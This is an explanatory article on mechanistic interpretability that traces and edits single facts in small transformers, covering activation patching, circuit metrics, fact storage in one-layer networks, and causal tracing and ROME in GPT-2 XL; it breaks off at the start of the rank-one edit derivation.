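# Tracing and editing the pathways of single facts in small neural networks

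## How a small language model answers, and how its computation is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next fragment a probability. It learns facts through training, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next) until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. A trained model will usually continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". To trace that fact, researchers look for the parts of the network that produced the word. They record the network's internal numbers while it processes the prompt, alter some of them, and check whether the answer changes. To edit the fact, they then change the weights of those parts. Tracing and editing both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output.

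A fact in this work has three parts: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (located in the city of) and an object (Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe such a fact as a contingent connection between concepts, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. The three-part form has no good place for dates or exceptions, but it lets an experimenter vary the parts separately. Replacing "the Space Needle" with "the Colosseum" changes only the subject of the prompt, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" changes only the relation. An experimenter can also reword the prompt without changing the fact, as in "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", which helps show whether an edit changed the fact or only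 the model's answer to one sentence.

### From the prompt to a score for "Seattle"

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Space" is probably one token, and "Needle" may well be two. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts run such experiments, mentions that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Token counts matter because several of the experiments copy numbers from a position in one prompt to the same position in another, which requires the two prompts to line up token for token.

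Each token becomes a vector, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, the vector has 768 entries, and twelve layers work on it in turn. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that it is nothing more than a sum:

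residual stream after layer 12 = embedding + twelve attention outputs + twelve MLP outputs

The sum leaves out a rescaling step before each layer, which for any one input is roughly multiplication by a constant. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the input, whereas the weights are the same for every input. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each term contributed to it, and most methods for tracing facts rely on this.

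Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, and only this part moves information between token positions. At the last position of the prompt, the network starts from the embedding of the word "of", which contains no information about the Space Needle. Attention heads must bring that information from earlier positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their residual streams, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that separate computations determine which positions a head copies from and what it copies, so each can be studied on its own.

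No position receives information from a later one, so what the network computes at "Needle" cannot depend on the words "is in the city of" that follow. At most, the network can gather generally useful information about the Space Needle there. It can pick out the city, as opposed to the height or the architect, only at a later position.

The other part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without input from the other positions. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by another matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Logits have no fixed zero point, and the network converts them to probabilities by comparing each one with all the others. If "Seattle" has the highest logit at the position of "of", it is the most probable next token. The network computes a prediction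 at every position of the prompt, but only the last one is used for the answer.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP consists of neurons, usually four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer. Every neuron owns two vectors of weights. One of them, w, decides which inputs make the neuron fire. The other, c, is its write vector, and decides what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it does. For an input vector x the neuron contributes

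a × c, where a = φ(w · x)

Here w · x is a number that measures how well the input matches w, and φ is a fixed function that brings negative values to zero or close to it. The number a is the neuron's activation. The MLP's output is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus a constant vector in some models.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this equation as a lookup table. The vector w is a key, and the neuron fires on inputs that match it; the vector c is the value returned. Unlike an ordinary table, this one returns many values at once, each in proportion to how well its key matches the input. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly, and graduate students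 looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, though a pattern only had to appear in three of the 25 pieces to count. Together, the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the text. Patterns in the lower layers tended to be superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

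The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's write vector into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in the first ten layers. From layer 11 onwards the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but the great majority of neurons still had no match. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. The key-value reading therefore describes the arithmetic well and what makes neurons fire fairly well, but it does not by itself imply that a neuron holds the entry "Space Needle: Seattle".

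Superposition is one reason to doubt such tidy entries. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data with sparse features, meaning that few occurred at the same time. The network gives each feature its own direction, but the directions are not quite at right angles, so the features interfere slightly. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Each neuron then takes part in several unrelated concepts, and editing one neuron's write vector risks disturbing all of them. Researchers find such neurons throughout language models. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition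 remains unproven for large language models, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Because they suspect superposition, many researchers work with features extracted by training an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, instead of with neurons.

### Recording activations

The basic tool is the hook, a small function that a researcher attaches to a chosen place in the network's code. When the computation reaches that place, the software passes the activation to the function. The function can save a copy and leave the activation unchanged, or it can return a different value, which the rest of the computation then uses. With libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight, this takes a few lines of code. These libraries need access to the model's weights, so nearly all such work by outside researchers uses models that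 anyone can download.

One can compute logit contributions from saved activations. The logit for "Seattle" is the dot product of the final residual stream and u, the unembedding vector for "Seattle". Since the residual stream is a sum, so is the logit, and a neuron with activation a and write vector c contributes a × (c · u) to it. If a is 2 and c · u is 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the logit. Other neurons may subtract from it, and these negative contributions can be large. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured eighteen models and found that the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net total. A list of the largest contributions without their signs can therefore be very misleading.

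The calculation also measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 marks "Needle" as part of a landmark in Seattle, and an attention head in layer 9 copies that mark to the last position. The calculation would attribute this contribution to the head and miss the neuron's part in it.

A related technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network had stopped there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third when applied to the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. This shows that the information is present in that state, but one has to intervene in the computation to find out whether later layers use it.

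### Removing an activation

Ablation means taking away a component's contribution and seeing what happens to the answer. If removing an attention head leaves the probability of "Seattle" where it was, then the head was not needed for it, or at any rate something else could stand in. There is no such thing as simply removing an activation, however, because later layers expect a vector and something has to go in its place. Three replacements are common:

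- Zero. This is the easiest to implement. But zero is an arbitrary value to the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.
- An average of the component's activation over some set of prompts.
- The component's activation on another single input, for instance a prompt about a different landmark.

Setting a neuron to zero can have a different effect from replacing its activation with an average. Suppose the activation is about 5 on practically all text. It carries no information about the Space Needle, but setting it to zero may disrupt the later layers, which never received a zero there during training. Using the average would leave it at about 5 and have almost no effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with an average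 or with its value on another input deletes what varies across the chosen prompts and keeps what is constant. This is usually desirable because researchers want to study the fact and not, say, English grammar. The result therefore depends on the prompts used to compute the average, so the description of the experiment should include them.

### Activation patching, with a worked example

Activation patching uses the third kind of replacement, a value from another run, and is much more informative when that run is chosen carefully. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a prompt like "The Colosseum is in" contains many kinds of information: the text is English, it states a fact, the fact concerns a place, and the place is the Colosseum. Ablation identifies components that matter to any of these, while patching between two prompts that differ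 in one respect identifies only the components that process that difference. For example, changing the landmark helps find the components that process the landmark, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" helps find those involved in selecting which attribute the network retrieves.

For the Space Needle the procedure might go like this, with invented numbers throughout:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60.
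2. Run a corrupted prompt of the same length in tokens, about a landmark in some other city. "Seattle" now gets 0.05.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one place, say the output of the layer-6 MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, put in the saved value from the clean run. "Seattle" gets 0.38.

The gap between clean and corrupted is 0.55, and the patch closed 0.33 of it:

(0.38 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60

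So the patch recovered 60 percent of the gap. A researcher then repeats the third step for other layers and positions to map where patches matter.

For this pair of prompts, the clean value at this one place is enough to move the answer well over halfway towards "Seattle", even though every other input is about another landmark. This is causal evidence that the output of that MLP carries information which distinguishes the two landmarks, and that later layers use it.

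The clean output of the layer 6 MLP reflects everything computed before it in the clean run, including the work of layers 1 to 5, and the patch carries all of that over. The experiment therefore doesn't show that layer 6 stores the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and produces "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the right answer, even though the neuron needs the head to detect the combination.

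Recovery scores at different places do not add up to 100 percent, so a score of 60 percent does not mean that the remaining 40 percent sits elsewhere. A patch at layer 8 might well recover 80 percent because it includes most of what layer 6 did. A score can also exceed 100 percent or fall below zero. Because only the landmark differed between the prompts, patching does not detect components that would respond in the same way to any landmark, such as one that makes the answer a city rather than a colour, however important they are.

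The 60 percent depends on the scale. The same three numbers give a recovery of 82 percent in log-probabilities and 73 percent in log-odds. Heimersheim and Nanda consider probability a poor choice for exploratory work, because components add to logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They most trust the difference between two logits, which here is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of the other city. This measure is also flawed, because a patch that merely damages the network will lower the wrong answer's score and so look like progress towards the right one.

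Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. The two directions can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If the answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, since B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, while corrupting one has no effect because the other is still enough to produce it. Real transformers contain both arrangements, so a sweep in only one direction can miss important components.

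Causal tracing, the method used in the best-known experiments on facts, is a variant of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of using a second prompt.

### Circuits, and how to score them

After enough patching, a researcher may propose a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them thought to produce the behaviour. For the Space Needle, it might consist of a few MLPs at the subject's last token, two or three heads that copy from there to the end of the prompt, and the paths joining them. Barez and colleagues express the usual tests of a circuit as ratios.

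A circuit is necessary to the extent that the behaviour disappears without it. With made-up numbers again, if ablating the circuit lowers "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.12, the necessity score is 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.80. The circuit is sufficient to the extent that the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left. If ablating everything outside it leaves "Seattle" at 0.45, the sufficiency score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Sufficiency is a harder test than the patching experiment above, where the rest of the network kept running and could pass the restored signal along any route.

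Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit produces the same output as the whole model, and by the same mechanism. In practice researchers measure the match in output, typically by ablating everything outside the circuit and computing how much of the original logit difference remains. Checking that the mechanism matches is much harder. Barez and colleagues report that many researchers count a circuit as faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient, but that circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and sparse at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour. Miller and colleagues found that even the measured match in output changes with the ablation method, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of that method.

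### Scoring an edit

Suppose someone changes the model's weights so that it places the Space Needle in Denver. Researchers measure how well such edits work with three scores, each averaged over many edits.

Efficacy measures whether an edit works on the edited prompt, for example whether the model now completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Denver". Some researchers count an edit as successful when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, others only when it becomes the model's most probable answer, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on rewordings of the prompt. Specificity is the share of unrelated facts that the edit leaves unchanged, and it is more informative when the facts tested are similar to the edited one, such as the city of another Seattle landmark.

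Each score is easy to raise on its own. An edit that raised the logit of "Denver" on every prompt would have perfect efficacy and a perfect paraphrase score, but it would ruin the model. An edit that worked only on one exact string of tokens would score well on efficacy and specificity but fail on paraphrases, and arguably it would not have changed a fact at all. Oskin similarly notes that any edit will take effect if it is strong enough and do no harm if it is weak enough. An efficacy score is therefore of little use without a measure of side effects.

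### Two aims of editing

Most edits are meant to change the model's output, either to correct a wrong or outdated fact or to replace a true one with a false one as a test. An edit succeeds if the new answer appears where it should and nowhere else, even if nobody understands the network any better afterwards.

The other aim is to change the network so that people can understand it, ideally without changing its output. Barez and colleagues describe work that limits, during training, how many weights or neurons can take part in a computation, so that features overlap less. Oskin replaces the function φ in each neuron with one that preserves the order of its inputs, which makes it easier to tell from the weights what drives the neuron. Such changes succeed if a person can say what a component does and the claim holds up when tested. They usually reduce accuracy or convenience somewhat.

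The two aims can help each other, since a component with a known job is an obvious place for an edit. But either can be achieved without the other. Rewriting a fact may work without making the network any easier to understand, and a network may still give the wrong city even when its structure is clear.

### Why researchers use small models

In this field, "small" networks range from single-layer networks trained in minutes on invented data to language models with a few billion parameters. GPT-2 small is among the smallest of those trained on real text. Oskin compares models trained by other people that have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. GPT-3, already a large model in 2020, has 96 layers. Most of these methods cannot be used on the commercial systems of 2026 because their developers do not release the weights.

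Researchers study small models largely because experiments on them take less computation. For one pair of ten-token prompts, patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at every layer and position takes 120 runs of the model, and patching each MLP neuron at every position takes 368,640. Small models also allow experiments that would take too much computation on large ones, such as training the same network several times from different random starts to see whether the same structure comes back. With the smallest models, the experimenter can write the training data and so know exactly which facts the network had a chance to learn.

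Hoping to understand a network completely, Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it again. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of attention, the network can also use tokens from further back. These networks are simple enough that one can read their behaviour from the weights. But Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs, which they had much less success in understanding, and much of the evidence on factual recall points to MLPs.

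Researchers don't yet know how far results from small models carry over to large ones. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, and weaker support for the idea that they represent things in the same way. If that is right, researchers might use a study of GPT-2 small to predict correctly that a larger model gathers information at the subject and moves it to the end of the prompt, but the study might not help them find the neurons that do this.

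## Invented facts in a one-layer transformer

When GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", it is hard to tell how much of the answer was memorized. A model might get some landmarks right from clues in their names. To avoid this, some researchers train very small transformers on made-up facts. They draw the answers at random, so no fact gives a clue to any other, and accuracy above chance can only come from memorization. They can also calculate how much information the network has to store, and freeze some parts of it while training the rest to see where the facts end up.

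### Two places to keep a fact

In a one-layer transformer, the facts could be stored in the weights of the attention heads and the MLP, or in the token embeddings. In the associative account, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and the weights pair each subject and relation with its answer. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store a set of facts in its attention or MLP weights, and that the number of weights it needs is nearly proportional to the number of facts.

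*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes (its answers under the various relations), and that the MLP only selects the attribute for the relation in the prompt.

A tiny example shows the difference. Suppose a network has to learn four facts:

- Ada was born in Oslo and works in Lima.
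- Ben was born in Lima and works in Oslo.

Each prompt has two tokens, such as "Ada" and "born-in". Attention adds Ada's vector to the vector for "born-in", and the MLP receives the sum. The goal is to change Ada's birthplace to Cairo.

In the associative version, every token has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and every fact has one neuron. The neuron for Ada's birthplace has input weights w = Ada + born-in and activation max(0, w · x − 1). The prompt "Ada born-in" gives w · x = 2, so the neuron's activation is 1. A prompt that shares only the subject or only the relation gives w · x = 1, and "Ben works-in" gives 0, so the activation is 0 on the other three prompts. The neuron's write vector is the vector for Oslo. Replacing it with the vector for Cairo edits the fact without changing the embeddings or the other three neurons.

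Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, build a similar MLP, but they square w · x instead of cutting it off. They use three neurons for each subject-answer pair so that the MLP can also fill in a missing relation or subject.

One neuron per fact is expensive, and more economical designs spread each fact over many neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write the simplest memory of this kind as a matrix with one term per fact:

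W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Here k is the key of a fact and v is the vector of its answer. In an MLP, the pattern of neuron activations that a prompt produces can serve as the key. Multiplying W by k₁ gives the wanted answer, v₁, scaled by k₁ · k₁, plus every other answer in proportion to how much its key resembles k₁. These unwanted additions are called cross-talk. Adding (v_new − v₁)k₁ᵀ to W edits the first fact. This changes many weights slightly and disturbs other facts only to the extent that their keys resemble k₁. The rank-one edit that researchers later used on GPT-2 XL has the same form.

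**The geometric version.** Give each city a short code: Oslo is (1, 1), Lima is (1, −1) and Cairo is (−1, 1). The embedding of a person consists of a birthplace code followed by a workplace code:

Ada = (1, 1 | 1, −1)

Ben = (1, −1 | 1, 1)

The MLP must keep one half and set the other to zero. For each entry z, it can use a pair of neurons that compute max(0, z + g) and max(0, −z + g), where g depends on the relation token. The first neuron's output minus the second's is z if g is 0, but if g is −1, both neurons output 0, which removes the entry. The token "born-in" sets g to 0 for the first half and to −1 for the second. The MLP then adds the halves, which gives (1, 1). The dot product with each city's code gives Oslo a score of 2 and the other cities 0.

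Changing the first number in Ada's embedding from 1 to −1 changes her birthplace to Cairo. The MLP doesn't need to change, and editing it would affect other people too, because the model uses the same neurons for everyone. Reversing the sign of the first entry inside the MLP would also give Cairo for Ada, but it would leave Lima and Cairo tied as Ben's birthplace.

Putting the two halves side by side is the same as adding two vectors, each with zeros where the other has its code. A trained network doesn't have to keep the codes in separate entries, but it needs different vectors for Oslo as a birthplace and Oslo as a workplace. Ada and Ben have the same two cities with the roles swapped, so if each city had only one vector, both embeddings would be the same sum of Oslo and Lima.

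The geometric design needs few numbers per subject. The length of a code for one of N possible answers grows only with the logarithm of N, so with R relations, each embedding needs on the order of R log N entries, and the MLP needs about as many neurons. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding of 6R log N + 1 entries is always enough. As they acknowledge, the network's total size still grows with the number of subjects, because the embedding table has a row for each one. The design moves the facts from the network's other weights into this table but does not compress them.

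### What training produces

To find out which design a network learns on its own, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation randomly paired the subjects one-to-one with the same 4,096 answers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti had given each relation its own answers, which makes the task easier because a token like "born-in" can favour all cities over all occupations. When relations share answers, the network has to learn which of the subject's attributes belongs to which relation.

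They trained each network at embedding sizes from 32 to 768, with three random starts for each setting. As a control, they repeated everything with the input embeddings frozen at random values, so the network had to store the facts in its other weights.

With trainable embeddings, a size of 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations. With frozen embeddings, 16 relations required a size of 512. The theorem's formula gives at least 800 for the same case, so it is a very loose upper limit, but it is useful for predicting how the required size grows. A separate test of this growth used 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, and measured the smallest embedding that gave 95 percent accuracy with the MLP held at 64 neurons. Each doubling of the number of subjects added a roughly constant number of entries to trainable embeddings, but roughly doubled the required size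 of frozen ones. When the MLP widened along with the embedding, networks with frozen embeddings needed a size proportional to the square root of the number of subjects. This would be expected if the MLP held the facts, because widening both makes the number of MLP weights grow with the square of the embedding size.

A rough count also suggests that the MLP could not have held all the facts. Sixteen relations make 65,536 facts, which take about 700,000 bits to specify. At embedding size 128, the MLP has about 131,000 weights, and the table of input embeddings has about 524,000 numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models store around two bits per parameter. At that rate, the MLP could hold well under half of the facts, and the embedding table could hold all of them. But the network also trained an output matrix as large as the table, so the count alone does not show where the facts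 were stored.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map for each relation from a subject's embedding to the vector of the right answer, and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps were almost perfect with trainable embeddings wherever the network had enough capacity, but did no better than chance with frozen embeddings, as one would expect of random vectors.

They then intervened to check that the network uses this information. They used the map for one relation to compute the smallest change to a subject's vector that would swap its answer for another, and gave the altered vector to the MLP. This is the same edit as in the Ada example, but in a trained network. They scored each swap on whether the answer changed as intended and whether the subject's answers to all other relations stayed the same. The scores were high in every network with enough capacity, though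 they tuned one setting of the swap and reported the best result.

Their most informative experiment replaced every fact at once. They drew a new random set of facts and froze the whole network except the subject embeddings. Then they used the fitted maps to calculate, without any training, the embeddings that should encode the new answers. The MLP reached what the paper calls "substantial accuracy" on the new facts, whereas it would have scored at chance if it had memorised the old pairs. The same procedure gave results near chance in the control networks, which had learned with frozen embeddings. The main network's MLP had evidently learned to select an attribute from whatever embedding it received.

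### Mistakes in a network that is too small

The two accounts also predict different mistakes. If an embedding is too small to keep a subject's attributes apart, they overlap, and the selector should tend to return another attribute of the same subject. In the example, the network would answer "Lima" when asked for Ada's birthplace. A network that looks up pairs in its weights has less reason to make that particular mistake. Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error in networks that had to learn 16 relations:

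| Input embeddings | Embedding size | Accuracy | Errors that gave another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Trained | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

If wrong answers were random, only 0.37 percent of them would be another attribute of the same subject. When the trained network of size 48 answered wrongly, it typically ranked the right answer third out of 4,096. On average, it gave 36 percent of the probability to the right answer and 34 percent to the subject's other attributes, which looks very much like a mixture that the MLP had failed to separate.

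The frozen networks made this mistake less often at similar accuracy, but their rate of 39 percent is still about a hundred times chance. The kind of error is therefore useful evidence about how a group of networks stores facts, though a single error of this kind is only weak evidence. Language models sometimes confuse related facts in a similar way, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave that comparison for later work.

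### Editing by swapping the whole MLP

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, approached the matter from the other end. They chose a list of facts and calculated the weights of an MLP that would hold it. The list pairs keys with values, such as countries with capitals, and each key and value has a given vector. The calculation has three steps:

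1. Give each value a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of values. A random matrix produces the codes.
2. Choose half of the MLP's input weights at random, and solve a system of linear equations for the other half, so that each key produces the code of its value.
3. Use the random matrix again to expand the code into a full-length vector that scores higher with the right value than with any other.

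If the value vectors are well spread out, the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F for F facts. No design can make this number grow more slowly, because the number of bits in the list also grows in proportion to F log F. In practice, these MLPs needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the ones that Nichani, Lee and Bietti had designed. MLPs that learned the same lists by ordinary training needed about 20 times fewer still, so the calculated weights show a possible way to store facts efficiently but are probably not what training finds.

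The next task was to get a transformer to use such an MLP. Dugan and colleagues froze the MLP, placed it in a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the network to find a key among meaningless tokens and return its value. An ordinary transformer might memorise the facts in its other weights, so they made four changes:

- The MLP and the transformer use the same embeddings, which stay frozen.
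- There are no residual connections, so information cannot bypass the MLP.
- The rescaling step before the MLP is frozen.
- Attention can choose which positions to copy from, but it has to copy their vectors unaltered.

To check that the trained transformer relied on the MLP, they replaced the MLP with one that held a different list. Without further training, the transformer answered from the new list with over 99 percent accuracy.

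They then moved on to sentences about books and their authors, with real titles and names and one book per author. The network now also had to learn ordinary wording, so they added a small trainable layer beside the fact-storing MLP, with a router that sets how much each contributes, and gave the attention head small MLPs for choosing positions. In this experiment they trained the fact-storing MLPs instead of building them with their formula. Swapping in an MLP with new pairs of books and authors again gave over 99 percent accuracy on the new facts, and the loss (a measure of prediction error) on all other tokens rose by only about 3 percent.

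This allows some of the facts to be corrected by training a new MLP on the corrected list and replacing the old one with it. Dugan and colleagues compared this simple method with the rank-one edit, its successor MEMIT, and AlphaEdit, a later relative of both, in a network that stored 16,000 facts. When a tenth of the facts changed, replacing the MLP scored about twice as high as the other methods on a single measure that combined efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity.

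Garcia and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, repeated the comparison in July 2026 and reported scores of 0.999 for swapping and 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best other method. But the gap depends a good deal on the MLP. When they used an MLP with calculated weights, swapping still scored above 0.98, but the best other method reached 0.847.

The comparison is also rather unequal. The other methods were designed for large pretrained models, and Dugan and colleagues had to adapt them to a single layer, although they did search for good settings. More importantly, the methods used different information. A rank-one edit inserts a new fact without a list of what else the weights store. Swapping the MLP requires a complete list of what the MLP should hold, including all the facts that should stay the same. This list is available for an invented world but not for a pretrained model, whose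 MLPs also do work unrelated to facts.

Garcia and colleagues found another reason why an MLP that stores its facts perfectly may be of little use to the transformer around it. Attention delivers the key mixed with traces of the surrounding tokens, and the mixture gets worse as the number of irrelevant tokens grows. An MLP on its own recalls a fact as long as the right value scores higher than every other, even by a small margin. Inside a transformer, the margin has to be large enough to withstand the noise. In a test with 2,048 facts, at some MLP widths the MLP alone recalled everything but the complete network still made mistakes. The margin shrinks as cross-talk builds up, so noise easily causes errors when an MLP is filled to capacity. Dugan and colleagues had noticed a similar trade-off, in which adjusting the embeddings so that an MLP could hold more facts made the MLP harder for a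 transformer to use.

### How both results can hold

Ravfogel and colleagues let training change the embeddings, and the facts went there. Dugan and colleagues froze the embeddings and kept the facts in the MLP. When Ravfogel and colleagues also froze the embeddings, as a control, the facts had to go into the weights. One replacement experiment changed the facts by swapping the embeddings and keeping the MLP, and the other did so by swapping the MLP and keeping the embeddings. The book experiment also has only one relation, so an MLP has nothing to select. The two results don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that the same architecture can store facts in either place, depending on which parameters training can change.

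Pretraining adjusts all of a language model's parameters, so these experiments cannot show which arrangement such a model uses. It probably doesn't store many facts in its input embeddings as the small networks do, because most names consist of several tokens, and those tokens also appear in other contexts. For example, the embedding of "Needle" is used for sewing needles as well as for the Space Needle in Seattle. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the sum of attributes may instead form in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

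They looked for it in five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters, by fitting linear maps from the activations at that token to the output vector of the right answer. For facts about people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. On a separate set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the right answer ranked first 53 to 55 percent of the time in three of the models. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 percent of the time.

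So a good deal of information about a subject is present in a simple form by the middle layers. But this part of the work included no swaps, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. Even if the geometric account is right about those layers, something must have added the attributes to the subject's vector, and it could well have been earlier MLPs working as associative memories. A deep model could then use both mechanisms in sequence. Real facts also have regularities that random ones lack. For example, someone born in Oslo probably speaks Norwegian, and a network can save space by storing the rule and its exceptions.

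The example of Ada gives one more reason for caution about pretrained models, where most editing methods change MLP weights. In the geometric version, her birthplace is stored in her embedding. But adding an MLP neuron that fires only on "Ada born-in" and writes (−2, 0) would change the code for Oslo into the code for Cairo. The edit would work perfectly even though the MLP had never stored the fact.

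## GPT-2 XL: tracing one fact and rewriting it

Researchers who train a network on invented facts can decide in advance which parameters are free to store them, but with a pretrained model they can only search for the facts afterwards. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They traced the facts mostly to MLPs in the middle layers, then rewrote single facts by changing one matrix in one of those MLPs. They called the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and researchers now call the general approach locate-then-edit. ROME did very well in their tests, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the tracing explains its success.

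### Causal tracing

Like other activation patching, the method compares a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run with one clean activation restored. All three use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the two corrupted runs, the researchers add noise only to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the noisy embeddings carry little information about which landmark the prompt names.

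The total effect is the drop in the probability of "Seattle" from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation is how many percentage points the probability rises in the corrupted run when that activation is restored.

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, and repeated each one with ten draws of noise. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. This effect in the middle of the network was a new finding. Restoration also had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

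They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. A fact traced to "layer 17" has therefore been traced to a block of ten layers centred there.

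Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs themselves help recall the fact. They again restored the residual stream at one layer, but now froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later one worked about as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. So the early state needs processing by the middle MLPs before it can help the model recall the fact, and the later states already contain the result of that processing.

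These are averages, and some facts do not fit them. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from the title rather than recalling anything specific about her. The results also depend on strong noise, because with a third of the usual standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to measure the effect of restoration.

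Based on the averages, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of that subject to the residual stream. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle MLPs could store any fact. To test this, they tried to write new facts into just one of them.

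### Deriving the rank-one edit

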